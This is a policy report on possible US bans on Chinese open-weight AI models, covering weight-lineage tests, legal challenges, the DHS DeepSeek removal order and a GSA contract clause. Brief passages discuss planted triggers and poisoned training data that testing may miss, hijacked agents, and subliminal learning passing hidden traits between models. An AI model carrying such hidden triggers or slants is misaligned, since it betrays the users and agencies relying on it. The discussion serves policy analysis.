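Merging makes a model's origin even harder to trace. The simplest merge averages the corresponding weights of two models with the same design. Suppose one person trains Qwen on medical questions, another trains it on legal ones, and a third averages the two and publishes the result as "ProfessionalChat". The new model comes entirely from Qwen, but its name doesn't show this and its hash matches no file that Alibaba released. A fourth person may then merge it with another model.

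Many users of a model never see its weights. A programmer who used Composer 2 saw Cursor's brand and could not have inspected the weights on Anysphere's servers. An AI bill of materials would help if the vendor knew which models its product used and reported them honestly. A vendor that built its product on ProfessionalChat might not know that it was using Qwen.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

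Someone who has the weights of two models can test whether the models are related. Developers normally start training a new model from random numbers, so the weights of two models trained separately should not match in detail, even if the models learned from the same text. A fine-tuned copy starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small processing units. Their order is arbitrary, because reordering them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Unit 17 in one model therefore has no particular relation to unit 17 in an unrelated model, but in a fine-tuned copy it generally does much the same job as in the parent. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this difference into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*.

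The researchers make many copies of one model with its units in random order, and measure how closely each copy resembles the second model. If the two models are unrelated, the original order should produce no better match than the random orders. With T shuffled copies, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled copies that match at least as well}}{T+1}$$

For example, if the original order matches better than each of 999 shuffled copies, p is 1/1000. This calculation doesn't depend on what data either developer used, so two companies would not look related just because they trained on the same web pages.

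Zhu and colleagues tried tests of this kind on the 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests also worked when one model had received extensive further training. But they fail if someone disguises the copy by reordering its units or changes the model's design.

The researchers therefore developed a second test, which pairs units by how they respond to inputs instead of by position. It then checks whether two different parts of a layer lead to the same pairing, as they should if the models share an ancestor. The test detected that Meta had made a Llama model with 3 billion weights by cutting down one with 8 billion, and it still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Its results behaved like probabilities in the experiments but are no longer exact probabilities, which matters if a company faces a penalty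 and disputes the result.

A cruder comparison caused such a dispute in July 2025. An anonymous group called HonestAGI compared how widely the weights varied in each layer of a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It reported a correlation of 0.927 and concluded that Huawei had built on Qwen, which Huawei's laboratory denied. A high correlation proves little unless we know how often unrelated models of similar design score as highly, which is the problem the shuffled copies solve.

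Neither of Zhu and colleagues' tests is designed to detect distillation. If an American company trained a new model from random weights on millions of Qwen's answers, its weights would have a separate origin from Qwen's, so the tests should show that the two sets are unrelated. To enforce a ban that covered distilled models, officials would need other evidence, such as watermarks or records of the training data. They also couldn't compare the weights of a product like Composer 2 unless the vendor provided them.

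### Emergency powers and "informational materials"

A president who wanted to act without Congress would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows restrictions on foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The Commerce Department's power to block foreign technology it considers a security risk is based on the same Act.

Congress added an exemption to the Act in 1988 and widened it in 1994. The exemption bars the president from using the Act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, compact discs and news feeds. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to ban TikTok under the Act, but federal judges in Philadelphia and Washington blocked the ban, partly because TikTok's users share such material.

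No court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify. A company challenging a ban could argue that weights are a published file of numbers that researchers study and share, much like a dataset on a compact disc. The government could reply that people download a model mainly to use it for tasks, and that nobody reads the file. The government's position would be weaker if the download came with a research paper and was free to the American user, because it would look more like publishing than trade.

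Congress could avoid this problem by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024, but the law would still have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

### Whether a ban would restrict speech

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption software much like a weapon and required a licence to export it. Posting the code online counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, sued for the right to post several on a website.

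In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges on a Ninth Circuit panel found that the export licensing rules for encryption software unlawfully restrained speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. In April 2000, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

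These cases help an opponent of a ban less than people sometimes suggest. People write and read source code, while an automated process sets a model's weights and hardly anyone can interpret them directly. The judges who ruled for Bernstein said that much software is surely not expressive. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

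A Chinese developer operating abroad could not claim First Amendment rights of its own, but its American users could. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request in writing any communist propaganda mailed to them from abroad before the post office would deliver it. A professor who studies political bias in Qwen would be a stronger plaintiff than a business user such as Airbnb, because the professor needs the model itself for research and publication. An exemption for research would remove much of the professor's claim.

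The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland*. A 2024 law barred app stores and American hosting companies from supporting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. The court assumed that the First Amendment applied and asked whether the law served an important purpose, unrelated to suppressing speech, without restricting much more speech than necessary. It accepted that the risk of the Chinese government obtaining sensitive data about TikTok's 170 million American users justified the law.

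The same justification would support a ban on DeepSeek's app, but a self-hosted model sends DeepSeek no data. To ban the weights, the government would have to rely on other risks, such as hijacked agents and insecure code, and explain why testing or labelling would not be enough. Citing political slant would be particularly risky, because a law aimed at the views a model expresses would probably face the strictest level of judicial review. The Supreme Court took care not to rest the TikTok decision on what the app showed its users.

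Even if a ban survives in court, the government may not enforce it. President Trump postponed enforcement of the TikTok law for about a year while negotiating a deal for TikTok's American business.

### Whom a ban could reach

Both the TikTok law and the Commerce Department's 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, targeted suppliers and did not punish ordinary users. A ban on Chinese weights could work the same way.

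| Who | What a law could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud companies | Stop offering the models as a service | Customers who load the weights onto rented servers themselves |
| Repositories such as Hugging Face | Remove the models and known derivatives | Renamed copies, foreign repositories and file sharing |
| Software vendors | Disclose the models they use and leave out prohibited ones | Vendors that lie or do not know a model's origin |
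| Banks, utilities and other regulated companies | Keep the models out of sensitive systems and show inspectors that they have done so | Models hidden in suppliers' products |
| Individuals | Delete their copies | Nearly everyone, unless officials search private computers |

These measures could greatly reduce commercial use. Airbnb has lawyers, auditors and a reputation to protect, and would almost certainly comply. But the Kaspersky ban had an advantage these measures lack, because Commerce could cut off updates, and antivirus software becomes less useful without them. A downloaded model keeps working without any contact with its developer.

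A ban would also fail to stop many of the most dangerous users. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House Homeland Security Committee cites. Removing DeepSeek's models from American repositories and companies would have done little to prevent these break-ins.

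A ban could even make some users less secure. War on the Rocks warns that compliance rules may push developers towards less regulated services, including ones hosted in China. A start-up that could no longer rent Qwen from an American cloud company might use Alibaba's API instead, and send its customers' data to Alibaba. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to restrict the Chinese service at least as tightly as the weights. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China expert Samm Sacks argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server. This is true for data, but flaws in the weights are present whoever runs the server.

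CNAS (2026) proposes a lighter approach for cloud companies, in which the Commerce Department would set best practices for security testing of models from untrusted developers and publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. Testing can catch ordinary weaknesses before they reach thousands of customers, though it cannot rule out a planted trigger.

### What a ban would cost

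In July 2026, nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump and other officials to oppose a ban. They said a ban would kill hundreds of American companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They asked for targeted safeguards instead.

Two days later, 32 technology companies and organizations published a broader defence of open weights. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, one of the two companies that the start-ups expected to benefit from a ban. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that they admitted the developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders still need models as capable as the attackers'. In the version of the letter that Microsoft (2026) published,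 they also argued that open weights let customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on a single provider.

In December, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, again argued for preserving access to open-weight models, saying that companies in many industries benefit from lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, had written in August that companies save money by using cheaper models for simpler tasks (BSA, 2026, *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem*). She warned that restrictions would raise costs and reduce competition, and asked agencies to judge products on performance, security and fitness for purpose. Her post does not estimate the added cost. It also does not mention China, so it is a better argument against restricting open weights in general than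 against restricting Chinese ones.

Airbnb's two systems handle about 330,000 exchanges and summaries a day. If each used 5,000 tokens and a replacement model cost $1 more per million tokens, Airbnb would pay roughly $1,650 more a day, or about $600,000 a year. If the replacement cost $10 more per million tokens, the extra cost would be about $6 million a year. Airbnb could easily afford the smaller amount, but a start-up with the same traffic and little revenue might not. Hundreds of start-ups could therefore fail, as they predict, but that depends on how much they use the models and how good the cheapest permitted alternative is.

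### Whether dependence would cost more

Supporters of restrictions reply that the savings are temporary. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will ignore security problems to save money at first, and that China knows this. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Chinese developers are operating at heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidized computing. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

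These are good reasons to expect future models to become more expensive or harder to get, but weaker reasons to fear losing a model already in use. Alibaba cannot switch off Airbnb's copy of Qwen, and where the licence permits continued use, new terms for later versions don't affect that copy. Airbnb could still lose access to the next improvement. If American developers had stopped making competitive open-weight models by then, Airbnb would have to keep an ageing model or pay for a closed one.

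The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories and robotics companies adopt AI, and that the data they gather from real use could give China advantages that American developers would find hard to copy. An American ban on the models would not interrupt that process in China. American companies that host the models themselves contribute to it only if they send their data back.

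### Paying for an American alternative

The argument about dependence on Chinese models supports building a substitute at least as strongly as it supports a ban. Bot Mutiny reports that the top American open-weight model placed tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking the House committees reviewed. The investigators examined whether American policy leaves companies with a choice between expensive closed models and cheap, capable Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). The chairmen concluded that the United States needs a national effort to produce models that companies can download and adapt.

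Someone would have to pay for an open alternative to Chinese models, because a developer that gives away its weights cannot charge for each copy. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for open models. The ATOM Project, a campaign that Nathan Lambert launched the same year, called for a laboratory with at least 10,000 advanced GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting that many would cost about $175 million a year, before salaries and data. Over ten years that would be $1.75 billion, about a third of the cost of the programme to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. Even 10,000 GPUs might not be enough to compete with the leading Chinese developers. Lambert works at the Allen Institute, which would be a natural candidate for the money.

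Other proposals rely less on public money. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbor that would protect developers from some legal claims if they met set conditions. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that US rules penalizing open weights would let other countries lead in open models.

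An American open-weight model would carry the same risks as any open release, but a good one would make narrower restrictions much easier to follow. DoorDash says it could move most of its systems to another model almost immediately, but it needs a good enough alternative.

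## The DeepSeek removal order and the bills that would go further

The government can decide what runs on its own computers without deciding whether to impose a general ban. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had, but it did not publish the order until October. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but does not define that phrase. Members of Congress have proposed broader rules. One would count a model distilled from a listed developer's model as a derivative of that model.

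### How a FASCSA order is made

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the Act to a 2017 DHS directive telling agencies to stop using software from Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. Congress wanted a standing procedure for such cases. The Act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that any person may sabotage a product, add an unwanted function to it, extract data or otherwise tamper with it to spy on users or disrupt their work.

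An order goes through five steps:

1. Someone inside or outside the government refers a supplier to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a committee of officials from seven agencies.
2. The council reviews public and non-public information. It may recommend exclusion, which stops agencies from buying a product, or removal, which makes them take it out of their systems.
3. The council tells the supplier which criteria it applied and, as far as secrecy allows, what evidence it has. The supplier has 30 days to object.
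4. One of three officials decides whether to issue an order. The Secretary of Homeland Security covers civilian agencies. The Secretary of Defense covers the Pentagon and most national security systems. The Director of National Intelligence covers the intelligence agencies and any system that holds sensitive compartmented information, a category of closely guarded intelligence.
5. The supplier has 60 days after learning of the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington.

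Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) describes this process as centralized and deliberative. It is also largely secret, because the notice in the third step stays confidential unless an order follows.

The court can overturn an order that is arbitrary, violates the Constitution or the Act's procedures, or lacks substantial support in the record. The government may show the judges classified evidence that the supplier never sees. In September 2026 the same court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, relying on a broad reading of FASCSA, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. The Pentagon had used a separate power in the Act that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its own purchases without the council.

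The majority in that case accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This reasoning would apply to DeepSeek's hosted service, but not to the published weights of R1, which DeepSeek can no longer change. DeepSeek may have missed its chance to argue this. If DHS notified the company on 24 July, its 60 days ran out on 22 September, four weeks before the order became public.

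### The first order, against Acronis

The Director of National Intelligence issued the first order in July 2025, more than six years after Congress passed the Act. The order is against Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software. It took effect on 11 July and has no end date, according to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*. It bars Acronis and related companies from contracts that involve the intelligence agencies or systems with sensitive compartmented information.

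The Director's office made the order public on 18 September by posting it on SAM.gov, the government's website for contractors, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). National Law Review notes that the posted order gives no reason. The listing refers readers to an announcement on the intelligence agencies' classified network, so other suppliers cannot tell what worried the government about Acronis or whether their own products raise the same concern.

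### What the DeepSeek order requires

DHS was more open about DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued on the council's recommendation. The order's cover gives 24 July as its release date, but DHS published it on 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). Johnson's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. Whichever date is used, the ban had applied for months before vendors could read it.

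Agencies must exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from purchasing, including from approved product lists and online marketplaces. Unless they seek an exception, they must also "immediately" remove DeepSeek's products, its affiliates' products and third-party products built on DeepSeek implementations. Bot Mutiny mentions third-party products only under the removal requirement. Read literally, this means an agency could still buy such a product but would have to remove it at once.

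The order does not bind the Pentagon, Congress or the courts. It also exempts civilian agencies' national security systems and their systems for compartmented information. The fiscal 2026 defence act covers the Pentagon and, according to ETO AGORA's summary, national security systems within the intelligence community. Neither the order nor the act clearly covers a classified network at a civilian agency outside the intelligence community. An agency would be unlikely to put R1 on such a network, though, and an unpublished order may already forbid it.

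An agency that wants to keep a product must ask in writing "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". It must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a mission-critical function or the national interest, and describe any other ways of reducing the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, approves or rejects each request. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how the 60 days relate to the July date. The period ended on 22 September if counted from 24 July, but would end on 19 December if counted from publication.

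CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, may need an exception because it runs DeepSeek's models on its own servers. Section 1532 explicitly allows waivers for research and evaluation. Under the DHS order, CAISI would have to argue that testing is critical to its mission or in the national interest, which should not be difficult.

### The risks that DHS cites

Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. The company's servers are in China, where the government has broad powers to access private companies' systems. Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal information and may let it track the user. Employees and vendors may type sensitive material into the app, and DHS warns that this material could become useful intelligence. Research cited in the order also found serious security flaws in the iPhone app.

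None of this applies to an agency that runs R1 on its own machines and keeps it from sending data out. Most of the order's interim advice does not apply either. Until agencies have removed the products, it encourages them to monitor their network traffic and log attempts to take data out.

One sentence does concern the weights: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." The malware claim is weaker than the claim about other vulnerabilities. Some older file formats for weights can hide a program that runs when someone opens the file, but DeepSeek published R1 in safetensors, a format that stores only numbers and labels. The scripts that came with R1 are short enough for a security team to read.

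The "other security vulnerabilities" rationale is more plausible. CAISI's hijacking tests and CrowdStrike's study of code written by R1 found weaknesses in the models themselves. Those results are a better argument for removing the weights than concerns about servers in China. They would also justify a narrower rule, such as a ban on DeepSeek models in agents that can send email or change files.

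The order doesn't cite the three agencies' accusations of distillation, which came out in September, after Mullin signed it. Johnson notes that some of the listed risks are specific to China, while others could apply to American models too. For example, any hosted chatbot receives what its users type, but the Chinese government can demand the data that DeepSeek's service collects.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning criticized the order for "overstretching the concept of national security" and turning trade and technology into political issues, and promised to protect Chinese companies' interests, according to Bot Mutiny. The objection has some force against the ban on offline copies, since DHS gave little evidence for it, but less against the ban on the app. China also limits foreign technology in its own government offices. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that new Chinese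 purchasing guidelines would phase out Intel and AMD processors from government computers.

### What "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could cover

The government faced a similar problem with Kaspersky. The 2017 directive covered Kaspersky-branded products but not Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Three months later, Congress banned anything that Kaspersky had developed or provided "in whole or in part". The DeepSeek order seems intended to close the same gap, but its wording depends on what a product's maker used, and it could apply broadly because software developers use so many things.

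The table applies the phrase to six products that a vendor might sell to an agency.

| Product | Does it run a DeepSeek model? | Do prompts reach DeepSeek? | Does the phrase cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that calls DeepSeek's API | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| R1, hosted by an American cloud company | Yes | No | Almost certainly |
| Fine-tuned R1 under a new name | Yes, an altered one | No | Almost certainly |
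| American model trained on R1's answers | No | No | Arguably |
| Payroll program whose author used R1 to write some of the code | No | No | Yes, if read literally |
| American model served with software that includes DeepSeek's code | No | No | Yes, if read literally |

The last case is common. In February 2025 DeepSeek released several free code libraries that make large models run faster, and vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models, can use them. In software, an "implementation" usually means a working version of a method, and these libraries fit that definition. On a literal reading, an agency might have to remove a server that runs only an American model.

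DHS probably didn't mean this, because none of the risks it lists comes from published code that anyone can inspect. The most sensible reading is that the order covers a product if it contains a DeepSeek model or sends requests to one. That would cover the first three products in the table but not the other three. It would also cover products whose prompts never reach China, so even this reading is broader than the data-transfer argument supports.

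An agency that downloads R1 directly does not need to interpret the phrase, because R1 is DeepSeek's own product. But it may struggle to find R1 in products it has bought. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes third-party products as hard to track. A product's brand may not show which model it uses, as Cursor's Composer 2 demonstrated. The agency has to ask the vendor, and separate contract rules determine what contractors must check and report.

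### Section 1651 and distilled models

Section 1651 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 lists developers, and its definition of a derivative model includes models made by distillation. A model that an American laboratory trained on R1's answers would therefore count as a derivative if DeepSeek is listed, whereas section 1532 does not clearly cover such a model.

Security is one argument for including distillation. CrowdStrike found that R1's political biases carried over to the Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from it. Traits can also pass from teacher to student without being visible in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, trained on those numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up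 from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models, so hidden traits are less of a risk for an American model with its own base. Such a model could still learn a slant that is visible in the teacher's answers.

Such a definition could cover many American models. Microsoft trained Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning on R1's reasoning traces, and Nvidia did the same with its Llama-Nemotron models. The Allen Institute also trains its open models on other models' answers. A rule meant to keep Chinese AI out of government could therefore disqualify some of the American models that might replace it.

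Somebody would also have to decide how much distillation is enough to count. A developer might fine-tune a model on a million examples, of which 2,000, or 0.2%, came from a listed model. A second developer might then train another model on the first one's answers, so any influence from the listed model would be two steps away. The kind of data matters too. A thousand well-chosen reasoning traces can improve a model considerably, but 2,000 routine translations would probably change very little. A threshold based on volume alone would miss that difference.

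Enforcement would be harder than for fine-tuned copies, because comparing weights does not reveal distillation. A watermark in the Chinese model's answers could reveal it, but only if the Chinese developer added one, and only to someone with the secret key, which that developer would hold. Officials would have to rely on what American developers disclose about their training data. Developers that publish their data, as the Allen Institute does, would be the easiest to catch, because other companies could keep their use of Chinese models' answers secret.

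Section 1651 was not law when the negotiated defence bill appeared. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released that text on 8 December and said it drew on the committee's own bill of 16 June and the bill the House passed on 22 July. AI was among the main China-related subjects in both chambers' proposals, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). The draft published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) did not yet have a bill number, and both chambers still had to vote. Negotiators often cut, rewrite or renumber a committee's provisions, so the definition of a derivative model is a better guide to finding this one in the final act than the number 1651.

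### Naming companies or naming countries

The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), a separate House bill, names a country in its title rather than a company. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The choice between naming companies and naming countries will remain whether or not the bill passes, because existing rules already do both. The DHS order names DeepSeek, as does Section 1532, which also has a second category that includes companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

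| Product | Rule that names DeepSeek | Rule on companies based in China | Rule on Chinese ownership or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Model from a Chinese start-up that has moved to Singapore | Missed | Missed | Caught if its owners are still Chinese |
| Model from an American start-up with a Chinese investor | Missed | Missed | Depends on the investor's share and influence |
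| Baidu's PaddleOCR, free software that reads text in scanned documents | Missed | Caught | Caught |

A rule that lists companies by name is the easiest kind to evade, because a company can sell a business or start another. Huawei sold its Honor phone brand in November 2020, and within months Honor was buying from American suppliers that could not freely sell to Huawei. Rules such as the DeepSeek order and section 1532 therefore also cover affiliates and successors, but a company founded by former DeepSeek engineers may not count as either.

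Lists also go out of date. DHS ordered DeepSeek's removal 18 months after R1 came out. By then CAISI had judged that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model available, and the DeepSeek order doesn't cover it. FASCSA works one supplier or product at a time, so covering every major Chinese developer would take a series of orders, each with its own recommendation, notice and chance to object.

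A rule based on where a company has its headquarters covers new developers automatically, but a company can avoid it by moving. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Ownership rules address this problem but require more investigation. If a Chinese fund owns 30% of a holding company that owns 60% of an American start-up, the fund's indirect share of the start-up is 18%. A 20% ownership threshold would not cover the start-up, but a test of influence might, depending on who appoints the directors.

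Country and ownership rules also cover products that pose far less risk. An archive might use PaddleOCR on an offline computer to turn old forms into text. The software has no access to an email account and doesn't generate opinions, and staff can check its output against the scans. A rule on Chinese AI would still treat it like a hosted chatbot. A country rule can also miss real risks. Acronis is Swiss, so a rule limited to companies based in the four countries would not have covered it, whatever the intelligence agencies found.

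Companies named in a law can challenge it as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a particular party without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. Kaspersky made this argument in 2018 and Huawei in 2020, and both lost because the courts treated the bans on buying their products as protection for the government rather than punishment. Congress can therefore name companies in a purchasing law with some confidence, though a ban on private use would be easier to challenge in court.

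DHS's reasoning fits a country rule better than an order against one company. Its main concern is that Chinese law lets the government demand data from private companies, which is as true of Alibaba and Moonshot as of DeepSeek. That concern supports a rule for hosted services that covers every developer Beijing can compel. For self-hosted weights, tests of particular models provide better evidence, and their results vary. A rule on weights could depend on those results and on what the software can do, so that an archive would not need CISA's permission to scan old forms. The vendor would still have to know which model its product contained.

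## The GSA contract clause of October 2026 and what contractors must do

Agencies rely on software vendors to tell them which AI model a product contains, so the government puts many of its rules on foreign AI into its contracts. On 19 October 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, introduced an AI clause covering foreign control of models. An older clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for government purchasing, requires contractors to watch for orders like the one against DeepSeek and to report any banned product they find.

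### From "American AI" to a test of control

GSA circulated a first draft in January 2026 and another in March. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), let contractors use only "American AI Systems", meaning systems "developed and produced in the United States". It also banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities", with no exception for allies or free software. An American AI assistant that used a French company's free speech-recognition model would have broken the rule, as would one built on Qwen. According to the lawyers Kramarczyk and Robbins, the ban also covered open-source data and research.

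On 17 June, GSA issued a revised draft that dropped the outright ban and narrowed the clause from all AI to large language models. The draft required contractors to "maximize" their use of models that American companies developed, managed and operated. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists a further criterion, that no entity under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government could develop or operate the core model. Incidental foreign components were acceptable if they brought no security risk or foreign control.

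Law firms disagreed about how strictly the proposed clause required freedom from foreign control. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) treats it as one of the qualities contractors had to maximize, which might leave room for a Qwen-based product if nothing else would do the job. Parker Poe (2026) describes it as a requirement for every model, which would rule out Qwen if Alibaba counts as being under Chinese government influence.

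GSA announced the final clause on 28 September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that can take effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI | Prohibited | American-run models preferred; core model free of adversary control | Requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control remain |
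| Open models and components | No exception | Incidental foreign components allowed | Contractors need not pass those requirements on for open-source components or fully open models |
| Disclosure | All AI systems, within 30 days of award | Models and the companies behind them, within 120 days of starting work unless the contract gave a date | Documentation on request; notice of a material violation within 72 hours |
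| Subcontractors | Contractor answers for every outside AI provider | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties apply to suppliers that handle government data |

The 120-day deadline comes from PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026), a summary of the June draft. That draft also gave contractors 30 days after award to say whether anyone had modified a model to comply with foreign law. This matters for Chinese models because Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values".

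### What companies objected to and what GSA changed

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Many concerned "flowdown", which requires a contractor to write its own duties into its suppliers' contracts. The draft treated anyone who designed, trained or released a model as a supplier with duties. A company that put weights online for anyone to download might therefore have had to accept government terms for a sale it had no part in.

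According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), Nvidia argued that such a publisher might never receive any government data. Nvidia said the publisher's models would be excluded from government contracts because it could not meet the obligations. Microsoft, which offers other developers' models on its cloud, also worried about how the rule would treat open-source and third-party models. PSC, a trade association of government contractors, called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable but welcomed the change to a risk-based check on foreign ownership (PSC, 2026).

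Palantir, which sells a platform on which customers can run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and said the agency had no authority to make a rule for the whole government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality or force its developer to reveal the steps in the model's reasoning.

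GSA largely accepted Nvidia's point. The final clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that supplies goods or services for the contract and handles government data. If a vendor downloads Llama and runs it on an American server, Meta does neither, so the vendor has no terms to pass on to Meta.

Palantir got less, because the main contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause, even when another company made the model. The contractor must now make "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, whereas the June draft required "due diligence" over developers, operators and others. The new duty covers fewer companies, but a contractor that makes no serious attempt to learn where a model came from would still break it. The clause no longer covers AI that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer says otherwise.

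GSA also removed most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", which many commenters had found too vague. The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend their use at any time. Those powers could matter for a Chinese model, given the political slant that CAISI has measured. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal, but that a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the meaning of "ideological content" was still unclear.

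### Why publishing the weights is not enough

The final clause classifies models by how much their developers publish. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, a "Fully Open Model" has its architecture, weights, code and datasets all open to public inspection. An "Open-Weight Model" has public weights, but its training code and data are not public. Only Fully Open Models get the exception from passing on foreign-control requirements.

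| Model | Weights public? | Training code and data public? | Exception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama (Meta) | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Yes | No | No |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | Yes | No | No |

A reasonable security argument for this distinction is that an inspector who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples, though finding them among trillions of tokens would be very hard.

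The exception may not make much practical difference. A developer that only publishes weights does not handle government data, so it is not a subcontractor and takes on no duties under the clause. It is less clear which models the vendor itself may use. Wiley's alert confirms that the clause still contains requirements on foreign control, but neither the alert nor Will's account gives their exact wording. A vendor with a Chinese base model needs to check whether GSA kept the June criterion on adversary control and, if so, whether it is now a preference or a ban.

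### Finding and reporting a banned product

The GSA clause covers AI that the government buys. FAR clause 52.204-30, in use since December 2023, puts FASCSA orders into effect. It is broader than the GSA clause in one respect because it also covers products that a contractor uses while doing the work.

In Roberts, Alvarado and Damalouji (2025), in *Order Up*, the lawyers describe what a contractor has to do:

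1. Check SAM.gov at least every three months for new orders.
2. If an order applies, make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether the company has supplied or used the banned product on the contract.
3. Report anything it finds to the contracting officer within three business days, and send a fuller report within 10 days after that.
4. Tell its subcontractors about the order so that they make the same inquiry.

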